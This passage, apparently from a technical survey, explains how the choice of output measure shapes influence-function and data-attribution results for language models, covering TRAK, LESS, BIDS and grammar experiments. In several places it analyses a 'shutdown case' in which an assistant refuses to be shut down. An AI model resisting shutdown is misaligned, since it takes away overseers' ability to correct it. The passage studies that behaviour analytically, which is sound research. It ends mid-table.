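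Log-odds and log-probAbility can rank training examples differently when an observable sums over several answers. One training example might raise the log-odds of an answer with $p=0.5$ by 0.1, while another raises the log-odds of a different answer, with $p=0.99$, by 1. Summing log-odds ranks the second example higher, by 1 to 0.1, but summing log-probabilities ranks the first higher, by 0.05 to 0.01 in the linear estimate. Summing log-probabilities therefore gives more weight to the answers the model is unsure about.

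Sometimes that is the aim. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looks for the training data behind a model's grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. If $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the grammatical sentence, the gradient of the loss on the pair is $-\sigma(-m)\nabla_\theta m$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the gradient as $1-p$ does. A pair with a margin of 4.6 gets about a fiftieth of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero, so the total mostly reflects weak preferences, which a change in the data is more likely to affect.

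### The raw logit and its rivals

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every $e^{s_i}$ by $e^c$, and softmax cancels the factor. No probability changes, but the raw logit of the answer goes up by $c$. A training example that raised all the logits equally would therefore influence the raw logit without changing what the model writes. The entries of the gradient with respect to the logits sum to 1 for the raw logit, but they sum to zero for the first three observables in the table for "Paris", so those observables don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount.

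The raw logit also doesn't account for the logits of competing answers. If a training example raised the logit of "Paris" by 1 and that of "Lyon" by 5, the score for "Paris" would improve even though its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.21.

Subtracting the logit of a rival token $k$ removes the shared constant:

$$s_y - s_k = \log p_y - \log p_k.$$

The gradient of this logit difference with respect to the logits is 1 for the answer, -1 for the rival and 0 for every other token. A constant added to every logit also cancels in the log-odds, but the log-odds compares the answer with all its rivals, weighted by their probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the logit difference and the log-odds would be identical.

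One can also take the softmax over only a chosen set of candidate answers. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about 31 entities, using only those 31 logits. The observable is the log-probability of the correct entity. Training examples then get no credit for teaching the model that the answer should be an entity, since that benefits all 31 candidates equally.

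A logit difference is narrower still. It suits questions such as why the model prefers "Paris" to "Lyon". A training example that raises both logits equally scores zero, even if it makes "Paris" more probable. Whether that score is appropriate depends on the question.

Most direct comparisons between logit differences and other measures come from research on model internals, not on training data. This research often uses activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, tracking the logits of both "Rome" and "Paris".

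The choice of measure can change the conclusions of such an experiment. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), patching GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of patching at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns which components matter for an output, compared three losses and generally got its best results with logit differences. These results are only indirect evidence about training data, because patches can make large changes to the output, while influence functions estimate the effects of small ones.

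### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attribution method built around log-odds. The method was designed to predict how a model's outputs would change after training on a different subset of the data, without training thousands of models.

TRAK starts by taking the log-odds of the correct class as its scalar output, $f(z;\theta) = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The cross-entropy loss is then

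$$-\log p = \log\big(1+e^{-f}\big),$$

which is the loss of logistic regression, however many classes there are. Splitting a problem with $c$ classes into $c^2$ two-class problems would have been another option, but for the 1,000 classes of the image dataset ImageNet that means a million of them.

TRAK next replaces $f$ with its linear approximation at the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $g_i = \nabla_\theta f(z_i;\theta^\star)$, one for each training example. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, $\phi_i = P^\top g_i$. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors, and the regression depends on the gradients mainly through these dot products.

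Park and colleagues then apply the Newton step for logistic regression, but leave out the leverage correction and the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ inside the inverse. The score of training example $i$ for a query $z$ is then

$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples. The inverse is the one from ordinary least squares. It matches $A^{-1}$ in the example of fitting a line, with projected gradients in place of the vectors $(1,t)$.

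In matrix form, the factors $1-p_i$ make up a diagonal matrix called $Q$. They appear because the model was trained on cross-entropy, not log-odds. By the identity above, $(1-p_i)\,g_i$ is minus the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so $Q$ converts the training examples' log-odds gradients into the negative loss gradients used to update the parameters. The gradient for the query is still that of its log-odds. Apart from the projection, the result is the influence formula with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in place of the Hessian. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

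Park and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on a two-class image dataset. They measured success by the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across models retrained on random subsets. The basic version scored 0.499. Leaving out $Q$ lowered the score to 0.391, and leaving out the inverse matrix lowered it to 0.056. Restoring the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$, which the theory calls for, lowered it to 0.403, and restoring the leverage correction made no difference.

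### Was log-odds the right choice?

Park and colleagues argue that the output function should be chosen so that the right amount of the problem is approximated linearly. If the output were the loss, TRAK would approximate a strongly curved function with a straight line. With log-odds as the output, TRAK linearises the network but keeps the curve of the logistic loss.

The choice of log-odds also relies on earlier evidence that they are close to a linear function of which examples are in the training set. Some of this evidence comes from *Datamodels* (2022), which fits such linear functions to the outputs of many retrained models. An appendix tests whether outputs are normally distributed across models trained on the same data. Almost every test rejected a normal distribution for the loss, the probability and correctness, but the results were consistent with one for the correct class's margin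 over the highest-scoring incorrect class, which approximates the log-odds. This supports the choice only weakly, because the test concerns noise between training runs, and *Datamodels* describes it as neither sufficient nor necessary for a linear fit to work.

TRAK's results don't settle the matter either. TRAK scored 0.271 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, against 0.037 for Koh and Liang's influence functions. But TRAK used twenty models and the gradients of all layers, while the influence functions used one model and only its last layer. The experiments that removed parts of the formula all kept log-odds as the output.

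Chang and colleagues compared output functions by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that state a given fact. They scored each search as one over the rank of the first such sentence. Averaged over 5,415 facts, the score was 0.295 with the loss, 0.293 with log-odds and 0.288 with the raw logit. They concluded that the choice made fairly little difference.

The identity suggests why. Chang and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output function, which turns a log-odds gradient back into a loss gradient, so the first two versions were almost the same method. The conversion fails for the raw logit because the loss also depends on the logits of the other tokens. The raw logit scored lowest, and extra training on the sentences it retrieved raised the answer's probability by 0.71%, compared with 0.87% for the other two.

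The same experiments showed a more serious problem with applying TRAK to text. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact came with only 300 distracting sentences, but 0.001 on the full collection. They blame this largely on $Q$, which TRAK computes from the average probability over a whole text, and on the lack of correction for gradient length. Each prediction has its own factor $1-p$, so an average over many tokens can't undo it for each one.

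Later researchers have kept the log-odds but disagree about whether to include $Q$. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses TRAK's estimator with $Q$ included. Yu and colleagues always use log-odds for the query and got better results after dropping $Q$, the opposite of what Park and colleagues found. The disagreement concerns the training gradient, because for a one-token query, choosing between loss and log-odds only rescales the scores.

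The table below gives the gradient of each observable with respect to the answer's logit and to the logit of another token $i$.

| Observable | Gradient: answer | Gradient: token $i$ | When the model is confident | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, $-\log p$ | $-(1-p)$ | $p_i$ | Shrinks towards zero | Totals that should favour uncertain answers; comparison with the training loss |
| Probability, $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $-p\,p_i$ | Shrinks towards zero, as it also does when $p$ is near 0 | How often the model gives the answer |
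| Log-odds | $1$ | $-p_i/(1-p)$ | Does not shrink | Changes in support for an answer that is already likely; larger changes in the data |
| Raw logit, $s_y$ | $1$ | $0$ | Does not shrink, but includes shifts shared by all tokens | Seldom suitable without a rival to subtract |
| Logit difference, $s_y - s_k$ | $1$ | $-1$ if $i=k$, otherwise $0$ | Does not shrink | Why the model prefers the answer to one named rival |

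## Scoring a whole completion, or one text against another

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a longer answer is a sum of single-token terms. For a completion $c$ with tokens $c_1,\dots,c_T$ that follows a prompt $x$, the observable is

$$f(\theta)=\log p(c\mid x;\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1};\theta).$$

Every term is conditioned on the prompt, but no term measures how likely the prompt itself is. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, the prompt is "The first President of the United States was" and only the tokens of "George Washington" are scored. A training text that made the prompt more likely without changing what the model writes after it would have no influence. A text that changed how the model processes the prompt could have a large influence, because the gradient also passes through that processing.

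### Surprising tokens

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Write $p_t$ for the probability of token $c_t$ and $\ell_t$ for its log-odds. The identity for single tokens then gives

$$\nabla_\theta f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t .$$

As in a sum over several answers, the terms to which the model gave low probability get the most weight. A token with probability 0.05 has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. Low-probability tokens often occur where the text could have continued in several ways. After "The first President of the United States was George", the next token, "Washington", is nearly certain, so "George" should get most of the weight.

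Influence is linear in the query gradient, so the influence on a completion is a sum with one term per token. These terms can show whether a document helps the whole answer or only one word of it. Not all software reports them separately. When Kreer and colleagues compared their method with EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature matrix that takes little compute to invert, the EK-FAC code they used gave only the total.

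### Length and information

Grosse and colleagues report scores on a scale where 1 means that adding one copy of a training sequence raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, or about 2.7. For the eight queries they plot on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Text with probability $p$ carries $-\log p$ nats of information, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. These completions carried far more than one nat, so no single training sequence came close to accounting for any of them.

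A longer completion has more terms in its sum, so its scores tend to be larger. This makes no difference when we rank documents for one query, but it does when we compare queries. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore divide each score by the completion's information content:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{nat}}(z)=\frac{\mathcal I_f(z)}{-\log p(c\mid x;\theta)}.$$

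If a document raises the log-probability of a 4-nat answer by 0.02, its score is 0.005 per nat. For a 40-nat answer, the same rise gives a score of 0.0005. An answer's information content is also the loss on it, so the document removes 0.5% of the loss in the first case and 0.05% in the second.

Another option is to divide by the number of tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) does this by defining the loss on a sequence as a mean over its tokens. The two normalizations can differ considerably, because a long run of nearly certain tokens raises the token count but adds little information.

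Dividing by information undoes the saturation of confident answers, but it also shrinks the scores of unlikely ones. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the influence per nat is the influence on the log-odds times $(1-p)/(-\log p)$, which is 0.995 when $p=0.99$, 0.72 when $p=0.5$ and 0.21 when $p=0.01$. When one kind of question has higher scores per nat than another, part of the difference may come from how confident the model was.

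### Heavy tails, abstract matches and word order

In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) recalled that the team had not known whether a few documents would dominate the scores, as they would if the model had memorised its answer, or whether every document would contribute a little. The result lay in between. The largest scores followed a power law, so very large scores were rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure. If many documents push the completion up or down more or less at random, their effects mostly cancel, but a total that leaves out negative scores still counts every upward push. They suspect that influence is more concentrated than these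 figures indicate.

The shift from shared words to shared themes in the shutdown case also appeared in other queries. In one, the prompt was a word problem about how many hair clips a girl named Natalia had sold over two months, and the completion was a step-by-step solution. The sequence shown for the 810-million-parameter model came from a lawsuit about the clips on an elevator cable. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a worked trigonometry problem, and the next was a step-by-step calculation of averages of how many friends people have. In another query, the assistant described Justin Bieber's time as prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 sequences all contained words from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies.

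Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the ten English sequences that had ranked highest for the originals. In the smallest model, those sequences had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence increased with model size. For simple facts, though, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the information needed, and for famous quotations, the top 100 included near-identical passages at every model size. Size mattered most when a sequence could match the query's meaning without sharing its words.

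Grosse and colleagues usually left sequences out of these lists if their influence came from only a handful of tokens, because such sequences often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether these sequences reflected errors in the method or real influence.

The most surprising finding was that influence depended on word order. The top sequences for the "George Washington" query all mentioned the first president before the name. That order might have been more common in the training data, so Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training sentences about an invented country. The prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion was "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence to the small amount that the name had by itself, with the rest of the sentence deleted.

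The same thing happened with translation. One training text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, its influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the preceding text and its upper layers form the detailed predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would then update what the model does after the name, but not the parts that produce it. Their evidence came only from influence scores, but in the talk Grosse pointed to later fine-tuning experiments by other researchers on the "reversal curse". In those experiments, GPT-3 was trained on a relation in one order and did no better than chance when tested in the other.

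### Facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues used completion scores to ask whether a model that solves a maths problem is retrieving the answer or following a procedure. They studied Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 that needed reasoning, such as doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation. The observable covered the model's full reply, including its working. For each question, they scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

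Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 highest-ranking documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, so its lower figure for facts doesn't show that it relies less on documents containing the answer. They had also chosen the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document that supports a wrong answer need not contain the right one.

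For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of some of the documents outside the top 500 found steps of the working that the top 500 lacked, so those steps were not missing from the sample. The documents that did rank highly often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, code or formulas for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document's score for one reasoning question also tended to predict its score for others of the same type, but this was mostly not the case for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures.

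The choice of observable may account for part of this contrast between facts and reasoning. When asked for $(7-4)\times 7$, the smaller model first wrote that $7-4=3$ and then that $3\times 7=21$. The earlier working made the token "21" nearly certain, so that token contributed little to the gradient. More of the gradient would come from choices about how to set out the solution, which documents with similar working can teach. A document containing "3 × 7 = 21" could therefore rank low even if the model had memorised the product. Scoring only the answer, directly after the question, would better test for memorisation.

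Layout can't be the whole explanation. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation between the scores of reasoning questions and those of control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, removing documents with high scores also lowered the model's accuracy. However, 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data. If the models rely on rare documents for reasoning, the sample could have missed them, although Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

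### Subtracting a second text

A document can raise the log-probability of a completion through its topic, its tone or a single common phrase. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that scores based on test loss picked out training examples that shared generic concepts with the query, and not the particular trait under study. We can remove some of these effects by choosing a second text, $b$, that resembles the first, $a$, in everything but the feature of interest. The contrast is then

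$$f(\theta)=\log p(a\mid x;\theta)-\log p(b\mid x;\theta),$$

and its influence is the influence on $a$'s log-probability minus the influence on $b$'s.

Suppose that one document raises the log-probability of $a$ by 0.050 and of $b$ by 0.049, while another raises $a$ by 0.010 and lowers $b$ by 0.010. Ranking by $a$ alone ranks the first document higher. The contrast reverses the order, because the first document scores 0.001 and the second scores 0.020.

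When two texts start with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel exactly in the contrast. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" share their first three words, so the contrast depends only on the pronoun and anything after it. If each pronoun is one token, the difference between their log-probabilities is the logit difference from the previous section. "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" diverge after one word, and every later token has a different context. Training on a story about girls running might still raise the log-probabilities of both questions by similar amounts, but these effects cancel only approximately.

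A high contrast doesn't guarantee that the document makes $a$ more likely. It may only make $b$ less likely.

### A controlled test on grammar and facts

In *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used contrasts to check whether high-scoring sentences contain what the model had to learn. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself", and filtered out the training sentences that contained it. They trained one GPT-2-style model on all the data and another on the remaining sentences. They then gave both models minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the property, and kept the pairs where the first model preferred the correct sentence and the second did not.

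With 5.6 billion training tokens, filtering lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns from 75.0% to 49.9%, about chance. On sentences such as "There are few cars", accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 91.3%, perhaps because the filter had let some examples through. Filtering checks whether the model needed the removed sentences to learn a preference, since it would make little sense to look for the preference's source in them if it didn't.

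For each remaining pair, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million training sentences by the contrast and counted how many of the top ten contained the property. They compared three treatments of the curvature matrix. GradSim replaces it with the identity, TrackStar estimates it from products of compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer, like EK-FAC but without the eigenvalue correction. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences with the property, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

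| Correct and incorrect sentence | Pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, TrackStar was slightly ahead. A sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both parts of the fact, and no method got above 35% on a collection of openly licensed text or 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one part and 19% mentioned both.

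The influence methods beat the keyword search BM25 on some tests but not others. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, where K-FAC scored 30%, but the filter identified reflexive examples by the pronouns themselves, so a keyword search was bound to do well. BM25 roughly matched the best influence method on questions such as "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two grammatical patterns and on facts.

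BM25 failed on facts partly because the contrast removed some of the evidence along with the background. Subtracting the keyword scores for "Paris is in Germany" from those for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves only the countries, so any sentence about France scores about as well as one about Paris and France together. BM25 did much better when it ranked by the correct statement alone.

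This problem affects influence methods less because the gradient for "France" depends on the earlier word "Paris". Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave about the same results as the contrast for facts and for the sentences with "There are" and "Which". For reflexives and words like "anymore", the contrast found substantially more of the target sentences. Ranking by the incorrect sentence alone worked less well in every case. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that this is because the incorrect sentence represents only one of many possible mistakes ("The boy hurt themselves" would also be wrong).

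Their contrast differs slightly from the formula above because they rescale every gradient to length one, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also does. This stops training sentences with large gradients from dominating. But they rescale the query gradient of each sentence in a pair separately, so shared words cancel exactly only if the two gradients had the same length to begin with.

Length also affects which pairs count as learned. Each extra token can only lower a summed log-probability, so the sum favours the shorter sentence. Averaging over tokens creates a different bias, because the tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and leaves the other reflexives whole. When Sindlinger and colleagues switched from sums to averages, the number of reflexive pairs fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's score on them rose from 30.3% to 46.2%. For pairs testing words like "anymore", the number fell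 from 33 to 8 and the score from 50.9% to 27.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order under both scoring rules.

A sentence without the target property isn't necessarily a wrong result. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that a boy goes with "himself", and most of K-FAC's misses for grammar had some connection of this kind. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* gives firmer support, since removing the most influential sentences the grammar filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Some misses may also be labelling errors. Sindlinger and colleagues checked by hand the filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" and found that only 62% of the sentences it selected were correct matches.

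### Other ways of giving the same answer

The assistant in the shutdown case could have refused in countless ways, and the completion score concerns only one of them. Let $R$ be the set of all replies that refuse. The probability of a refusal is the sum of their probabilities, and the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(R\mid x)=\sum_{c\in R}\frac{p(c\mid x)}{P(R\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(c\mid x).$$

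The influence on refusing is therefore an average of the influences on every possible refusal, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. The reply that Grosse and colleagues scored contributes one term to that average, probably with a tiny weight.

That term can differ greatly from the average. Suppose a document raises the probability of one refusal from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers that of another from 0.04 to 0.03. The log-probability of the first goes up by 0.41, but the model is no more likely to refuse. The passage about a government with "no right to continue existing" may have worked like this in the smallest model, by making the phrase "continue existing" more likely in any reply, including one that agreed to the shutdown.

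Subtracting the log-probability of a reply that consents would remove some of this, especially if that reply used the same phrase. But the result would still depend on the particular wording, tone and length of the two replies. Grosse and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own results. Because they studied pretrained models, they say the scores bear on how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, not on why the finished assistant gave it instead of another.

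## Task averages, accuracy and broad traits

Someone choosing fine-tuning data usually wants better results on a whole benchmark, and someone investigating a cruel or flattering model wants to know where the trait comes from, whatever words express it. Both need an observable that covers many texts, not just one completion or a pair of them.

### Averaging over queries

The obvious choice is the mean loss on $m$ queries $q_1,\dots,q_m$. Because influence is linear in the query gradient, the influence on this mean is the mean of the influences, as with the two test losses in the regression example:

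$$f(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal L(q_i,\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal I_f(z)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal I_{\mathcal L(q_i)}(z).$$

We can therefore average the query gradients first and take one product with each training example instead of $m$. This also saves memory. Ruis and colleagues had to hold every query gradient in memory while they went through the pretraining documents, which limited them to about 80 questions. An averaged gradient takes the same space for any number of questions, but we can't use it to work out which question a document affected.

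*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) describes two ways an average can mislead: compensation, where opposite effects cancel, and dominance, where a few large scores outweigh the rest. Both appear in this invented example, where a negative number means the training example lowers the loss.

| Training example | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.30 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
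| B | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| C | +0.01 | +0.01 | -0.20 | -0.06 |

Example A has the largest effects, but they average to zero. Example C has the best average effect, although it worsens the results on two of the three queries.

One remedy is to rank the training examples separately for each query and then add up the ranks. That puts B first here. Vitel and Chhabra tried this and a voting scheme in which, for each query, the example that helps least gets the most votes against it. They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. Ranking and voting often beat the plain average. Both schemes also ignored queries that the model had answered wrongly, which may explain some of the gain.

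Ranks also discard information, since an example that comes first for a query by a wide margin gets the same credit as one that narrowly comes first. And a sum of ranks isn't the influence on any observable, so it doesn't predict a change that retraining could confirm. Dividing each query's scores by a constant is a milder step that only changes the weight of that query's loss in the mean.

We also have to choose whether to average over queries or tokens. Suppose one query has an answer of 2 tokens and another has an answer of 98. One document lowers the loss on each token of the short answer by 0.10, and a second document lowers the loss on each token of the long answer by 0.01. If each query counts equally, the first document scores 0.05 and the second 0.005. If each token counts equally, the first scores 0.002 and the second 0.0098. Averaging by token suits measuring how well a model predicts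 text in general, but on a benchmark that gives one mark per question, it makes the scores depend mostly on the longest answers.

### LESS

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use averaged gradients to choose fine-tuning data for a task represented by only a handful of examples. They first fine-tune the model on a random 5% of about 270,000 candidate examples of instructions and responses for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, they compute gradients for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

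The task may have several subtasks, such as different languages. For subtask $j$, the score of a training example $z$ is

$$\text{score}_j(z)=\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\bar g_{j,i},\,\Gamma_i(z)\big),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $i$ and $\bar g_{j,i}$ is the mean loss gradient over the subtask's queries. $\Gamma_i(z)$ is the training gradient after adjustment by Adam, the optimizer that Xia and colleagues used for fine-tuning. LESS gives each example its highest score on any subtask and keeps the top 5%. The formula contains no inverse Hessian. It estimates how far training steps on $z$ would lower the subtask's loss, which is a different question from how a finished model would change if $z$ had been absent.

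The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. LESS uses it because the gradient for a training example is an average over the tokens of its completion, and this average tends to be larger for short completions. With plain dot products, LESS mostly picked short examples. The examples it picked for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, had an average length of 19 tokens with dot products and 101 with cosines. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on BBH, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and on TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages).

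| Benchmark | Random 5% | Top 5%, dot products | Top 5%, cosines | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS also selected data that resembled the queries in more than surface features. For a Bengali question about a passage, keyword search returned Bengali text from an unrelated task, while LESS returned an English example of the same kind of question.

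LESS averages the query gradients within a subtask before rescaling the result, so a query with a large gradient can still dominate. For example, if two query gradients are at right angles and have lengths 10 and 1, a training example whose gradient aligns with the first has a cosine of 0.995 with their mean, while one aligned with the second has a cosine of 0.0995. Rescaling both query gradients to length one before averaging would make each cosine 0.707.

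Taking the maximum over subtasks keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also ignores harm to the other subtasks. A training example that helps with Bengali and hurts Finnish by the same amount scores as high as one that helps equally with Bengali and doesn't affect Finnish.

A method can select good training data without making accurate predictions for individual queries. When Sun and colleagues tested attribution methods on four datasets, LESS had an average linear datamodeling score of only 0.16, slightly below the 0.18 of LoGra, a compressed form of influence functions.

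### Several benchmarks at once

Taking the maximum works poorly when the subtasks have little in common. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, used LESS to choose data for seven benchmarks covering code, maths, logic, general knowledge and following instructions. Influence scores were higher on average for MMLU than for the other benchmarks, so LESS chose many examples for their predicted benefit to MMLU. But with 10% of the data, Llama-3-8B scored 64.7 on MMLU when trained on LESS's selection and 64.9 when trained on a random one. Its average over all seven benchmarks was also lower with LESS (44.4 against 44.9).

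Their alternative, BIDS, puts the queries on the same scale before comparing them. If $A_{ij}$ is the influence of training example $i$ on query $j$, BIDS replaces it with

$$\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that query. It then chooses examples one at a time. At each step it compares every remaining example with the average of those already chosen, and takes the one with the largest advantage on any query. Once the chosen data serves the maths queries well, another maths example adds little, so queries with less support get their turn.

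With the same 10% budget, BIDS raised the average to 46.0. But about two-thirds of its lead over random selection came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 17.8 to 23.4. The two maths benchmarks improved by about one point each, and the other four hardly changed. At 15% of the data, BIDS did worse than random selection on logic (63.7 against 65.2). The average benchmark score can therefore hide differences between tasks, just as the average influence can.

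Later methods have mostly tried to reduce the computation this selection requires. *ClusterUCB* (2025) keeps the mean within subtasks and the maximum across them, and *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes the scores on a smaller model built to approximate the large model's scores. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) avoids computing gradients for individual examples by training on the target examples and measuring how the loss on each candidate changes. Swapping the roles of the two datasets works as an approximation because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order.

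A handful of queries may represent a benchmark poorly. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) uses one gradient for the whole target set to weight each training example, and warns that the weights may overfit to that set. Averaging over the training data as well can lose the signal. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) tried to pick the best teacher model for a small student model learning maths, using the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the teacher's examples and those of validation examples. This average correlated only weakly with the student's performance.

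### Accuracy has no useful gradient

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the fraction of questions that the model gets right. If the model always gives its most probable answer, a tiny change in the parameters usually changes none of its answers, so the gradient of accuracy is zero and the chain rule gives every training example an influence of zero. At the exact point where an answer flips, accuracy jumps and has no gradient. Methods that estimate influence from covariances don't need the gradient, but other methods need a smooth substitute for accuracy.

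Loss is the usual quantity to trace, but it can fall while accuracy also falls. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options. Its probability for the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.1 on the first and drops from 0.55 to 0.45 on the second. The mean loss falls by 2.2, but the model still gets the first question wrong and now gets the second wrong too.

Sun and colleagues defend substituting loss for task-specific measures by arguing that the two correlate. Xia and colleagues are more cautious. They tracked validation loss and accuracy through fine-tuning and found that lower loss didn't always bring higher accuracy, a problem they connect with tasks that need long answers. LESS still raised accuracy in most of their comparisons.

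The mean probability of the correct answers is another smooth substitute for accuracy. For one-token answers, it equals the expected accuracy of a model that samples from its probabilities. The loss weights each log-odds gradient by $1-p$, while the probability weights it by $p(1-p)$. For a question with $p=0.001$, these weights are 0.999 and about 0.001, so a question the model has almost no chance of answering correctly gets nearly full weight under the loss and almost none under the probability. At $p=0.5$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Using the probability therefore favours training data that could change whether the model answers borderline questions correctly.

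Ruis and colleagues tested whether influence on loss finds data that matters for accuracy in the fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned a model, scored its fine-tuning examples by their influence on the loss for 50 validation questions, removed the examples that helped most, and fine-tuned the original model again. They compared EK-FAC influence functions with random removal and with TracIn, which here ranked examples by the dot product of the two gradients, without an inverse Hessian. They averaged each result over five runs.

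The first experiment measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, in GPT-2, a small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Removing 300 examples chosen by EK-FAC gave a perplexity of 23.05, compared with 22.45 for examples chosen by TracIn and 22.15 for examples chosen at random. The next experiments measured accuracy, using a 7-billion-parameter model and two datasets. DROP has questions about a passage, for which the model had to produce the exact answer, and RACE has multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning sets had 8,000 and 10,000 examples, respectively.

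| Dataset | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
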